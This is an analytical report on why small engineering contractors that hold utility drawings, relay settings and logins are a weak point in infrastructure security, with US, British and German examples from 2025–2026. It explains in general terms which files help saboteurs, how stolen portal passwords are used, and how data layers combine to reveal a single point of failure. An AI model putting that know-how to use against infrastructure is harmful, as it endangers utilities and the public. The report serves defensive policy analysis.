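# Small engineering contractors as a weak point in infrastructure security in the AI era

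## Contractors, infrastructure data and the argument in outline

Electricity companies, water utilities, railways and public works departments seldom design, survey and build everything themselves. They hire engineering firms, which need drawings, maps and measurements of the infrastructure, and sometimes a login to the owner's computers. The owner is the utility, public body or company that owns or runs the infrastructure and commissions the work. Many of the firms are small contractors, meaning design, survey, construction or maintenance businesses with fewer than about 250 staff. They receive and produce engineering data, meaning the drawings, 3D models, survey scans, maps, equipment lists and settings that describe a piece of infrastructure.

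An attacker who finds a utility hard to break into may try its contractors instead. The Institution of Structural Engineers' post *Cyber threats in engineering and construction* (2025) is by Mitigo, a company that sells cyber risk assessments to such firms. Mitigo says that criminals increasingly break into a smaller consultant or contractor and use that access to reach a larger firm, and that AI helps them write convincing fraudulent emails, evade detection tools and automate their movement through a network.

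### One project, from owner to maintenance firm

A fictional project shows where the files go. A transmission company wants to build a 40-kilometre, 220,000-volt line with a new substation at the far end. It hires a lead designer with 900 staff, which is much larger than the other contractors. The designer hires a 30-person survey company and a 12-person firm that specialises in protection equipment. Once the line is running, a 60-person maintenance firm takes over testing and repairs. The files these companies exchange are based on real specifications, contracts and tenders.

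The owner gives the lead designer a summary of how a substation will work before the designer has drawn anything. In S&C Electric's case study of its design work for a utility, each substation task started when the utility issued a document setting out the project's scope, together with single-line diagrams. A single-line diagram is a simplified circuit drawing in which one line stands for the three wires of a three-phase circuit. It shows how the transformers, circuit breakers and power lines are connected. In S&C's case, the diagrams also indicated the control logic that the utility wanted.

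The designer then produces many more drawings and other documents. A contract clause in Law Insider's *Substation Design Sample Clauses* requires plot plans, foundation plans, grounding plans, conduit plans, equipment drawings, general arrangement views and a bill of materials. Sargent & Lundy, a large design firm, lists wiring drawings, relay schematics and 2D and 3D physical drawings among its substation services. In the invented project, the designer also builds a 3D model of the control building, showing its rooms, doors, cable routes and equipment racks, and sends it to the builder and the equipment suppliers so they can check that everything fits.

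The survey company collects data on a much larger scale. Its aircraft carries a laser scanner (LiDAR) that measures the position of whatever the beam hits, producing a point cloud, a file of millions of coordinates. *Transmission Overhead Line and Underground Cable Survey* (2024), a standard from the Western Australian network operator Western Power, requires a strip at least 100 metres wide for a 220,000-volt line and at least 20 points per square metre. If the invented survey company flies the finished line to that standard, it records at least 80 million points. At substations, the scan must cover the whole yard and the surrounding property, plus a 100-metre buffer.

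Western Power wants the surveyor to classify each point in the cloud, so that a conductor at 220,000 volts carries a different code from one at 132,000 volts, a tree or a road. It also wants aerial photographs at a resolution of 15 centimetres and lists of poles and conductors matched to its own asset records. It may also ask for a model in PLS-CADD, a program for designing power lines. *Specifications for Surveying, Aerial Photography and Mapping*, a sample document from Power Line Systems, the maker of PLS-CADD, also requires video of the whole corridor and, on existing lines, a photograph of every structure.

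Western Power also emails its contractor a spreadsheet of the current on the line at five-minute intervals. The surveyor needs to know the load at the time of the flight because a wire that carries more current runs hotter and sags lower. The finished survey goes onto Western Power's shared network platform, or onto an authorised alternative that the contractor provides. The standard sets detailed rules for formats and accuracy, but none for what the surveyor does with its own copy.

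The 12-person specialist works on the protection system, which detects an electrical fault and disconnects the faulty section. The system includes relays, communication links, voltage and current sensors, the station's battery supply and the circuits that trip the breakers, according to the *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards in North America. Protection settings are the values and logic inside the relays. They determine, for instance, how much current must flow, and for how long, before a breaker opens.

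The designer sends the specialist these settings along with the wiring drawings. According to BIC Magazine's *Protective relay testing*, electronic settings files typically need proprietary software and a connection between the technician's computer and the relay, and they usually go through several revisions during a project. A technician's laptop can easily hold more than one version. Under a Texas utility's tender on BidNet Direct, for example, the contractor installs relay settings and firmware (a device's built-in software), tests each new relay and replaces equipment as needed.

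Good engineering practice can put more copies of design files into circulation. Staff at FERC and NERC estimated that between 18 and 36 percent of the protection failures in a data sample came from problems that testing before service should have caught. They recommend that the people who test the equipment also review the design before construction starts. If those people work for an outside contractor, the contractor needs the design files early. One participant in the review, however, did all such testing with its own staff.

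The maintenance firm comes last and receives the most useful set of data: the final drawings, the equipment list and the settings in force. In the invented project it also gets a remote login, so that its technicians can read a relay without a two-hour drive. That login gives access to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Office IT covers ordinary business systems such as email, file servers and accounts. The surveyor connects only to the owner's office IT, to upload its scans, while the protection specialist and the maintenance firm work directly on OT.

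### Why the copies stay

Design firms keep old project files mainly in case someone sues them. In the United States, a statute of repose bars claims against the designer once a fixed period has passed since the work was completed. Until then, the firm may need its files to defend itself. *Document Retention Guidelines* (2016), from the American engineering associations ACEC and NSPE, recommends keeping project records for that period plus three years. The advice covers final drawings, calculations, computer analyses and data supplied by the client.

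The period differs by state. CFMA's *The Importance of Record Retention in the Digital Age*, written for construction finance managers, uses ten years as its example, which would make thirteen under the guidelines. *Focusing on the Fundamentals* (Schwartz 2018) cites a standard contract between owners and engineers that recommends five years. If the invented substation opened in 2027, the designer would hold the owner's data until 2032 under the contract's recommendation, or until 2040 under the associations' guidelines. If the surveyor and the specialist follow the same practice, and the maintenance firm keeps its set for as long as its contract runs, four companies besides the owner will hold data on substantial parts of the substation.

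ACEC and NSPE favour destroying drafts when a project closes, though they concede that firms disagree about this. They also advise firms to download files from web links into their own project database and to store electronic records both on and off the premises. An owner that shuts its shared platform at the end of the job therefore removes only one of several copies. The guidelines do not cover clients with high security requirements, who are likely to impose their own rules on retention and destruction.

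### How a saved password becomes a stolen archive

Much of this exchange runs through online file-sharing portals, such as ShareFile and Nextcloud, where a firm swaps project files with clients and subcontractors. The portals are convenient because project partners can log in from anywhere, but someone who has stolen a partner's password often can too.

Hudson Rock, a company that sells monitoring for stolen passwords, traced one such series of thefts in *Dozens of Global Companies Hacked via Cloud Credentials from Infostealer Infections*. Such a theft starts when an employee downloads a file containing an infostealer, malicious software that copies saved passwords and browser data from the infected computer. Criminals pool the stolen data in large databases. A seller using the name Zestix searched these for the addresses of company portals and, by Hudson Rock's account, logged in with the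 stolen passwords. Some of the passwords had been in the databases for years.

The portals did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a password alone was enough to log in. Hudson Rock classes Zestix as an initial access broker, a criminal who sells access to organisations that have already been broken into. The person who steals the password may therefore not know the person who misuses the files.

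A buyer has several options. One is reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before or during an attack. Another is data extortion, which means demanding money in return for not publishing or selling the stolen files, with or without locking the victim's computers. Extortionists used to rely mainly on locking, and a firm with good backups could sometimes refuse to pay, but backups don't prevent stolen files from being published.

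An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction. It can open a folder of several thousand files, sort them by client and write up what it finds. This is useful to an engineer looking for a foundation detail from 2015, and equally useful to a thief with no engineering knowledge who wants to know whether stolen files are worth anything.

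### Store and route

Contractors expose owners in two ways. They store engineering data that someone can steal, and their logins, equipment or trusted relationships with owners can give an attacker a route into the owners' networks. Security specialists call a firm that provides such a route a "staging target", meaning a less protected organisation that an attacker breaks into to use against the intended one.

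An engineering firm can be a weak point solely because of the data it stores. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* reports that a seller claimed to have 139 gigabytes of data on three utilities, taken from Pickett and Associates, a Florida line-design and survey firm. Hudson Rock links the theft to a password for the firm's portal. Neither account describes any entry into a utility's own systems.

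A contractor can give an attacker a way in even if it stores no valuable drawings. Another company in the invented project has four people, who service the air conditioning in the control building. They hold no drawings that anyone would pay for, but they have an account on the owner's work-order system. A thief with that password can get into the owner's office IT. How much further the thief can go depends on how well the owner has separated its office IT from its operational technology (OT).

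Many firms both hold infrastructure data and have a connection to their client's systems. S&C Electric, for example, integrated its computer systems with those of the utility it was designing for, so it had a connection as well as the drawings. Deleting thirteen years of drawings and cancelling a live login are separate remedies, and each addresses only one of the two risks.

### The argument in five premises

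Set out in steps, the case that small contractors are a growing weak point runs as follows.

1. Small contractors hold sensitive engineering data about infrastructure.
2. That data helps someone who wants to attack the infrastructure or extort money over it.
3. Small contractors protect their systems less well than owners protect theirs.
4. Attackers do go after such firms.
5. AI lowers the attackers' costs of finding victims, breaking in, sorting stolen files and extorting payment.

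Conclusion: risk shifts towards the small firms that hold the data.

The last step in the argument is that cheaper attacks shift risk towards small firms, even though attacks become cheaper against everyone. This is because small firms were previously less likely to be worth attacking. A criminal motivated by money attacks a firm when *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the payoff and *C* the cost of the attempt. In a made-up example, a small surveyor might pay $20,000 and an attempt succeeds one time in ten, so the expected return is $2,000. If the attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour, the criminal leaves the surveyor alone. A large utility might pay $5 million with a 2 percent chance of success. The expected return is then $100,000 against a cost of perhaps $50,000, so the utility is already a target.

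If AI cuts both costs by four fifths, the utility remains worth attacking, and the surveyor, which now costs $1,000 to attack, becomes worth attacking for the first time. On this reasoning, most of the new victims are small firms, which are also far more numerous. This assumes that *p* stays constant, but *p* would fall if small firms defended themselves better, whether with AI or by other means.

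Premise 4 also has to cover motives other than money. Fortune (2022) reported US charges alleging that Russian state hackers ran campaigns against the energy sector until 2018, and a government can find an intrusion worthwhile without a ransom. For such an attacker, *V* is the value of the information or the access, and the argument depends more on premise 2.

Premises 1 and 2 are about contractors as stores of data. Someone who thinks stolen drawings are of little use to an attacker can reject premise 2 and still worry about the air-conditioning firm, because its password is dangerous whatever files the firm holds. The argument about contractors as routes into owners' systems replaces premises 1 and 2 with a single premise, that small contractors have working access to those systems, and keeps the other three.

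## What engineering files are worth to an attacker

The usefulness of stolen engineering data to an attacker depends on the files and on what the attacker wants to do. A saboteur wants to know what to damage and how to reach it. Someone breaking into a network looks for logins, addresses and device names, while a fraudster looks for who pays whom. A thief who plans to resell the files or extort money over them only needs a buyer or victim who thinks they are dangerous.

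### What each kind of file adds

The table sorts the files in a typical contractor's archive by their main use to an attacker. The lifetimes are rough estimates, because owners rebuild and re-equip at very different rates. Contracts and invoices aren't engineering data, but a firm may well keep them on the same server, where a thief would get both.

| Files | What they add for an attacker | How long they stay useful |
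|---|---|---|
| Foundation, drainage and road drawings | Very little | Decades |
| Route maps and survey scans | Sabotage: locations and access tracks, mostly visible from outside | Years to decades |
| Single-line diagrams | Sabotage: who depends on which equipment, and what has no backup | Until the owner rewires the site, often many years |
| Building layouts and 3D models | Sabotage: where the control room, doors and cable entries are | Often decades |
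| Alarm, camera and lock drawings | Sabotage and theft: what the security system covers | Until the owner replaces the system |
| Equipment lists | Network intrusion: which devices, and so which known flaws, to expect | Years for the devices, months for their software versions |
| Protection settings and control logic | Sabotage through OT: how equipment will react to a change | Until the next revision |
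| Network diagrams and logins | Network intrusion: a way in | Years for diagrams; logins until someone cancels them |
| Work and outage schedules | Sabotage: timing | Weeks |
| Contracts, invoices and contact lists | Fraud: who expects to pay whom, and how much | Months |

In the hypothetical project, nearly all of the surveyor's 80 million points record ground, trees and wires that anyone can see from a footpath. The files that need protection show a dependency (a hospital with only one supply), an access point (a cable duct into the control building, or the address of a modem) or a security system. A drawing can become sensitive during a project, for example when an electrician marks the alarm wiring on the floor plan of a control building.

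Some data loses its value quickly. A thief who finds three versions of the protection settings on a technician's laptop may not know which is in force, so the maintenance firm's set is worth more. Passwords should also expire quickly, but some that Zestix used were years old.

For criminals who want money, a contractor's billing paperwork may well be worth more than its drawings. A fraudster who knows that a surveyor is about to bill for the second stage of a job, and for how much, can email the owner a convincing request to pay into a new account. Protection settings are useful only to someone who can already reach the relays or damage the line, which rules out most criminals.

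Resale value is hard to judge. The seller of the Pickett and Associates files named a price, but an asking price doesn't show what anyone paid. In data extortion, the payoff depends on what the victim fears, so a file that is useless for sabotage may still earn a ransom if the contractor expects to lose its client over the leak.

### Harmless files that become sensitive together

Files that each reveal little can reveal a lot together, a problem security specialists call aggregation. Suppose the transmission company in the invented project runs 40 substations, and someone wants to know where and when a single failure would cut off an important customer. Over the 52 weeks of a year, there are 2,080 combinations of place and time to consider.

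| Layer added | Who has it | Substations left | Weeks left | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open map | Public | 40 | 52 | 2,080 |
| Planning filings that name the customers | Public | 6 | 52 | 312 |
| Single-line diagrams | Owner, lead designer | 1 | 52 | 52 |
| Maintenance calendar | Owner, maintenance firm | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The planning filings show that six substations supply a hospital or a waterworks. The diagrams show that five of them have two spare supplies and the sixth has only one. The calendar shows that the maintenance firm will switch off that spare for two weeks in October.

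The two public layers remove 85 percent of the combinations, leaving 312. The two private layers reduce those to two. If the thief has the calendar without the diagrams, and each of the six substations has two weeks of work planned, 12 combinations remain and the thief can't tell which of them matters. Protecting either private layer therefore helps the owner a good deal. The calendar is worthless by November, but the diagrams stay accurate for years and can be used with next year's calendar.

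The owner holds both private layers, so a thief who breaks into its systems could take them together. In this example, a thief who targets contractors instead has to steal from two of them, the lead designer for the diagrams and the maintenance firm for the calendar. In other cases, one contractor's archive may be enough if the contractor has already combined the layers for its own work. The archive may even hold a combination that no owner has. For example, an archive covering several utilities, like the one the Pickett seller advertised, could show where different companies' lines share a corridor or a bridge.

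### How much is already public

A 40-kilometre power line is visible in satellite images, volunteers draw it on open maps, and the planning application describes its route. Sceptics therefore argue that it makes little difference if a surveyor's copy of this information leaks, because an attacker can already get it for free.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested a version of this argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US officials had to decide which public maps to withdraw. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), its researchers imagined attacks on infrastructure, military and cultural sites to work out what information attackers would want. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial data (data tied to a location). From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive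 information.

The researchers asked whether each dataset would help an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere. Fewer than 6 percent (at most 37 datasets) looked useful. Fewer than 1 percent (at most six) looked both useful and unique, and federal agencies had already taken those offline or put them behind a password. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They had deliberately picked the most suspicious-looking data, so the shares for federal data as a whole were presumably lower. Companies, universities, local governments and private citizens often published the same information or better, according to the summary in RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*.

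This supports the sceptics on maps and route surveys, but much less on the rest of a contractor's archive. RAND found that information for choosing a target was abundant, while information for planning an attack on it was scarce. It advised agencies to look more closely at any public source that gave equipment layouts inside a facility or details of its security perimeter. It made an exception for target-selection data that reveals a little-known choke point, for example in a power grid. Designers and maintenance firms hold all these kinds of information. However, RAND also thought that attackers would get much of their planning knowledge from engineering textbooks and from people who had worked in similar plants.

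The study is more than twenty years old and dealt with physical attacks, such as explosives and stand-off weapons, so it is little help in judging the value of a relay setting or a network diagram. It also left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources, so the 6 percent figure can't settle the aggregation problem. RAND acknowledged, however, that attackers might get more from separate pieces by combining them.

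Combining sources used to take patience and some expertise. In the example above, someone has to notice that "Northfield 220" on the map, "NFD" on the diagram and "Site 14" in the calendar are the same place, and be able to read the diagram. An AI agent can do much of this work. *Wenn öffentliche staatliche Informationen zum Sicherheitsrisiko werden* (2026), from the German detectives' union BDK, makes AI part of its case for a new approach to state transparency "in the age of AI and hybrid threats". But easier matching doesn't supply a missing layer. An agent with only the map and the planning filings is still left with 312 combinations, so AI makes the private files that complete a set more valuable.

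### Germany's dispute over public infrastructure data

Germany debated this in 2026. According to the parliamentary question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026), an arson attack on a cable bridge in south-west Berlin on 3 January cut power to nearly 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses, and full supply returned on the fifth day. A far-left group claimed responsibility and wrote that its target was the fossil fuel industry, not the power supply, Clean Energy Wire reported.

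Within days, the energy industry association BDEW called for limits on transparency and open-data rules that could endanger critical infrastructure, and the Federation of German Industries soon joined it. On 28 January the governing coalition drew up a resolution, *Schutz Kritischer Infrastrukturen durch angemessene Transparenzregeln* (2026), which argues that public infrastructure data makes attacks, spying and sabotage easier. The coalition wanted the government to review data already online and remove it where necessary, according to heise's *Security First*. A suspicion that the arsonists could have used public site plans prompted these demands, but it was not evidence that they had.

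The next day the interior minister told parliament that fewer transparency duties would increase protection (Dobrindt (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern zum Gesetz zur Resilienz kritischer Infrastruktur*). But the Polish research institute OSW (2026) pointed out that the infrastructure protection law parliament was debating left out the ban some had demanded on publishing the exact location of energy and water networks. The government promised a separate initiative.

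In April the industry association BDEW (2026) went through the disclosure duties one by one, objecting first to the Infrastructure Atlas, a federal database to which operators must supply data about their networks. It considers the exemptions for critical infrastructure too weak, and warns that a planned telecommunications law would extend the duty to supply data. BDEW's members must supply the data, so they have an interest in the outcome besides security. Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners took the opposite view. In IFK's *Informationsfreiheitsbeauftragte* (2026) they accepted that the attack was a reason to protect infrastructure better, but warned politicians against using it as a pretext to treat openness in general as a security risk.

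The layout of the Berlin grid matters more to this dispute than either side's principles. The district had no alternative high- or medium-voltage connection, according to heise's *Missing Link*, so the grid operator had built in a single point of failure. A second connection would have protected the district regardless of what the arsonists had read. A passer-by can see a cable bridge but not that tens of thousands of homes depend on it, and RAND singled out this kind of choke point. There is a decent case for keeping such a dependency out of public documents, but a much weaker one for hiding the route of every cable.

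Withdrawing public data would not hide lignite power stations, which are easy to find without an atlas. *Anschläge auf Umspannwerke* (Steinke, Knodt and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that saboteurs had caused short circuits at substations near such power stations in two later events in Germany, one in Brandenburg and one in North Rhine-Westphalia. There was no large blackout.

The other event was a theft. In August, Berlin cut its building and transport departments off from the state network after a hack. Atug (2026), in *Überblick Land Berlin*, counted 1,212,898 stolen files on the dark web. If those files include drawings of cables or bridges, no transparency rule would have kept them private, and none would protect the copies that a contractor keeps for thirteen years.

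### Attacks that needed no plans

RAND also found that attackers who can't find the information for one attack can choose another method or target. This leads to a second objection, that many attackers don't need drawings. The best evidence for this is the 2026 attacks on American water systems.

In late July, attackers reached the controllers of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. These programmable logic controllers are small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, and many were reachable from the open internet. The attackers locked operators out by changing the devices' network addresses and passwords. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and some lost water pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA (2026), the US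 cybersecurity agency, reported that some places had to issue boil-water notices and run their systems by hand. It later put the number of systems targeted in July at more than 100 (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)).

Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert of 30 July mentions stolen plans. An attacker who can connect to a pump controller can lock the operator out without knowing where the pipes run. Both documents describe weaknesses in contractors' work that could give an attacker a route into the owner's systems, whatever files the contractors store. The FBI and EPA observed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who succeeded once might succeed again at another customer. CISA warned about cellular modems that operators, vendors or system integrators had installed and perhaps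 never documented.

In a related campaign, a group that US agencies judge to be affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. According to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026), the attackers first copied the project files, which contain a controller's program, then altered or deleted parts of them. At one victim, they loaded a file that kept the normal program running but overrode the instructions that held the plant within safe limits. Some of the changes disabled alarms and shutdown logic.

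So these attackers did use engineering data, and for a more dangerous purpose than locking people out. They took it straight from the exposed device, so they didn't need to steal it from a contractor. That could change if owners take their controllers off the internet, as the agencies are urging. Attackers would then lose their easiest source of project files, and the copy on a contractor's laptop would become more attractive.

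AI reduces attackers' need for some documents. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of controller. A security specialist quoted in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that attackers once had to get hold of such a device or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. The experts Axios interviewed said that AI cuts the time and expertise required, though they gave no figures. If they are right, a stolen manual is less useful to an attacker than it was, because an AI model can explain the equipment. But a model can't supply the settings a particular substation uses unless someone gives it the file that contains them.

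The second big case of the summer, a cyberattack that shut down a small British power plant for four days in July, is much harder to interpret. The government has confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and says that the wider energy system was never at risk. The Telegraph attributed the attack to hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, but the government has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that a group called APT Iran denied that Iran was involved.

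Officials have not revealed how the attackers got in, or whether they tampered with any controllers. "Nothing has been released about how this happened", a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ told Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The Next Web and Cybersecurity Dive don't mention stolen plans, but this is weak evidence that none were stolen, because the method is still secret, so the British case neither supports the objection nor undermines it.

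The closest thing to a leak of plans during the American attacks was a breach at Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes controllers for water utilities. The company discovered the breach on 31 July, and a week later a ransomware group called Barracuda posted what it said were nearly 850,000 company files, about 644 gigabytes. *Exclusive-Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the company and the FBI have both confirmed the attack. Micro-Comm told customers that the breach was unrelated to the attacks on water systems, and a co-owner said that the files contained no customer passwords and nothing about the company's remote access to its devices. Barracuda says that it works for profit and not for any government.

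A published list of the files names public customers, including a US military facility, and mentions product diagrams. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne told Vicens that the leak did not mean anyone had compromised a water system, but that the information could help hackers in the long term. That risk is worth taking seriously because an intruder could combine the files with other information. The internet-monitoring firm Censys can see roughly 200 of the company's systems online, and a customer list and diagrams would tell an intruder who found one of them more about it. Micro-Comm advised its customers to change their passwords as a precaution. Changing them makes any old logins useless, but the diagrams will stay accurate until the customers replace the equipment.

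## Why small firms are weakly protected

Premise 3, that small contractors protect their systems less well than owners do, is fairly easy to check, because the British government surveys businesses about their security every year. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses, which the polling company Ipsos questioned between August and December 2025. Most of the other recent surveys come from insurers, law firms and consultancies that sell to the kind of firm they question.

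### Protection by size of firm

Only 43 percent of British businesses with up to nine staff require MFA, compared with 79 percent of those with 50 to 249 staff and 90 percent of larger ones. These figures may overstate protection because they include firms that use MFA on only some networks or applications, such as email but not a file-sharing portal. Smaller firms are also less likely to have a formal incident response plan, which sets out who does what after a break-in. The shares for the same three groups are 21, 57 and 76 percent.

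| Percentage of UK businesses with | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal security policy | 31 | 52 | 75 | 89 |
| Staff training in the past year | 14 | 33 | 54 | 84 |
| An outside security provider | 44 | 64 | 70 | 42 |
| Any insurance against cyber risks | 45 | 55 | 61 | 54 |
| A separate cyber insurance policy | 8 | 15 | 24 | 32 |

Firms with 50 to 249 staff are the most likely to use outside security providers and to have insurance, so these two measures are exceptions to the pattern. Large firms may use fewer outside providers because they have their own experts. The insurance figures are less reliable than the rest because only half the sample, including 76 large firms, answered that question, and 22 percent of respondents didn't know whether they had cover.

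Few small firms employ anyone whose main job is IT, let alone security. When Ipsos asked businesses for the person most responsible for security, that person had an IT job title in only 3 percent of those with up to nine staff. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, it was most often an office manager (26 percent). In large businesses, 39 percent were IT directors, managers, technicians or administrators. Job titles are a rough guide, because a large company may have a security chief whom Ipsos didn't interview.

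Small contractors span the first three columns of the table, and the figures in those columns differ widely. A 60-person maintenance firm is probably closer to a large company in its use of MFA than to a four-person air-conditioning business.

The comparison also depends on the owner. A national transmission company belongs in the last column, but a town's water system may have only a handful of staff and may well be less secure than the engineers it hires. Many of the controllers that attackers reached in Minnesota were open to the internet.

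### Designers, builders and the American surveys

Engineering consultancies belong to the British survey's "professional, scientific or technical" group, which takes security more seriously than construction does. A board member is responsible for security at 41 percent of the 217 firms in that group, compared with 24 percent of the 262 construction firms and 31 percent of all businesses. Professional firms were also more likely than average to have sought outside advice on cyber threats in the past year, while only 35 percent of construction firms had. Designers hold much of the most sensitive engineering data, so construction's poor reputation probably overstates the problem at the firms that matter most here. But design firms are not necessarily all careful. An interviewee at one small professional firm said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

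American figures are less reliable. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) surveyed 125 construction executives, of whom 45 percent reported a formal security programme or policy and 91 percent said adopting AI had increased their exposure, according to Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026). Every company surveyed was using, piloting or exploring AI, whereas 45 percent of British businesses a year earlier considered AI irrelevant to them. Even allowing for the difference in country and date, Jones Walker's respondents probably come from larger or more technically minded companies than the typical subcontractor, so the share of small firms with a formal security programme or policy may be lower than 45 percent.

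Wipfli (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 308 American construction executives, and 70 percent reported at least one security incident in the past year, down from 80 percent the year before. In the British survey, 45 percent of construction firms had noticed a breach or attack. The two surveys define an incident differently and find their respondents in different ways, so the gap is weak evidence that American builders are worse off.

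Sources disagree on whether contractors treat cybersecurity as a priority. In a 2025 survey by the insurer Travelers, three quarters of construction respondents said that senior management championed cyber protection (ForConstructionPros, *Cybersecurity Tops Priority List for Construction Decision-Makers, Survey Finds*). But contractors rank cybersecurity low among their priorities, according to *How construction is dealing with cybersecurity in the age of AI* (Bousquin, 2026). What firms spend and the security controls they have working are better evidence than either source, because an executive can call security a priority without acting on it.

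### Fixed costs and the security poverty line

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on how many people a firm employs. Suppose a specialist costs $120,000 a year. That is $133 per employee for the 900-person lead designer in the invented project, but $10,000 per employee for the 12-person protection firm, which can't afford it. The protection firm will instead hire an outside provider for a few hours a month, as most British firms with 10 to 249 staff do. Answering each client's security questionnaire also takes a small firm almost as much work as a large one.

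Small firms struggle to pay for security more because of their size than because of thin margins, which people in the industry often blame. The American construction industry has a net profit margin of 6.6 percent, according to *Construction Industry Needs Assessment 2024* (2025) by CIRAS, Iowa State University's business support centre. That isn't desperately thin, but CIRAS counts 4 million businesses with a combined revenue of $3.3 trillion, so the average firm takes in about $825,000 a year and keeps about $54,000. A security specialist would cost more than twice that profit.

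The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organisation can't protect itself adequately, even if it wants to. Besides money, an organisation below the line lacks the expertise to choose and run its defences and the influence to make suppliers improve their products. A bank can tell a software company to add multi-factor authentication (MFA) or lose the contract, but a 12-person engineering firm has to choose from what is already on sale. Somewhat larger firms have this problem too. An interviewee at a medium-sized British wholesale or retail business had pointed out that its new customer-management software didn't support MFA, but the business adopted it anyway.

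The lack of expertise shows up in more than 500 security assessments that Mitigo analysed for its post on the Institution of Structural Engineers site. Most of the engineering, construction and architectural firms had bought security tools but had neither set them up correctly nor had them independently checked. Common faults included poorly managed user permissions, missing updates and MFA that an attacker could bypass. Many firms relied on their IT provider to judge whether its own work was secure. Mitigo sells independent assessments, so it has a commercial reason to stress this point, and it doesn't say how common each fault was. If its findings are broadly right, the British MFA figures include some firms whose MFA would not stop an intruder.

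### How project work makes it harder

A 30-person survey company has the same fixed costs as an accountancy practice of that size, but it also has to form a new team with strangers for every job. The security company Rapid7 notes in *Threat Landscape of the Building and Construction Sector, Part One* (2025) that construction projects often involve dozens of partners and sometimes hundreds. Someone has to give each partner access to the right files and remove it when they leave. In a firm without an IT department, that job tends to fall to a project manager, who hears at once from a partner who can't open a drawing but gets no complaints about an account that should have been closed.

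Rapid7, which sells security products, adds that staff spread over several sites can't easily check an odd request with a colleague, and that staff under tight deadlines are more likely to skip checks. Both claims are plausible, but Rapid7 gives no measurements.

Personal devices bring a related risk. In Britain, 66 percent of businesses (64 percent of those with up to nine staff) allow access only from company-owned devices. At the others, a surveyor may be able to open the firm's portal from a shared family computer. If a teenager downloads a game bundled with an infostealer, the malware steals the work password and everything else saved in the browser. The firm's antivirus software won't detect the infection because it isn't installed on that computer.

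Keeping files in case of a lawsuit makes the problem worse over time. The designer of the hypothetical substation is paid only until the job ends, but may have to protect the files for another thirteen years with money from other work. The firm's archive grows every year even if its staff doesn't, so a 12-person firm with thirteen years of projects may hold data on far more sites than its size suggests, while its security budget reflects only this year's income.

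### Who pays and who is harmed

A contractor pays the full cost of protecting its files, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on the infrastructure's owner and the public. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose the 12-person protection specialist is choosing how much to spend on security each year. A theft of its files would cost the firm $60,000 in recovery and lost work, and would cost the owner and the public another $540,000 for new relay settings, extra guards and the small chance of a serious attack. Each expected cost in the table is the spending plus the loss multiplied by the chance of a theft. The figures are invented.

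| Yearly spending | Chance of a theft per year | Expected cost to the contractor | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| $2,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $32,000 |
| $10,000 | 2% | $11,200 | $22,000 |
| $25,000 | 1% | $25,600 | $31,000 |

Spending $2,000 is best for the contractor, but spending $10,000 would be best for society as a whole. The extra $8,000 would cut the expected loss by $18,000 a year, but only $1,800 of that saving would go to the contractor. So even a well-informed, sensible firm underspends. Spending $25,000 would be too much even from the public's point of view.

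The $10,000 option would pay for itself if a theft would cost the contractor more than about $267,000, for instance because it would lose its biggest client. Making the contractor legally liable for the owner's loss wouldn't be enough if the firm had only $150,000 in assets. It couldn't lose more than that, however large the claim, so it would still choose to spend $2,000. An owner that bears most of the outside loss could gain by paying the extra $8,000 itself, provided it could check that the contractor spent the money on security.

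British firms report small losses from cyber breaches and attacks. Among all businesses that noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Among those with up to 49 staff that suffered a consequence, such as losing money or access to files, the median was £560, and one in twenty put the cost above £14,440. Only 3 percent of affected businesses mentioned damage to their reputation. These figures cover every sector and consist mostly of phishing (fraudulent emails and websites), so they don't show what the theft of a substation archive costs. They do suggest that a small firm's experience of attacks gives it little reason to spend more on security. DSIT and the Home Office also count only the cost to the firm that answered, not any harm to its clients.

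Clients could reward careful contractors with more work only if they knew which ones were careful. Only 48 percent of large British businesses formally review the security risks of their immediate suppliers, and 24 percent look further down the supply chain, at firms such as a protection specialist hired by a lead designer.

### Whether size is really the problem

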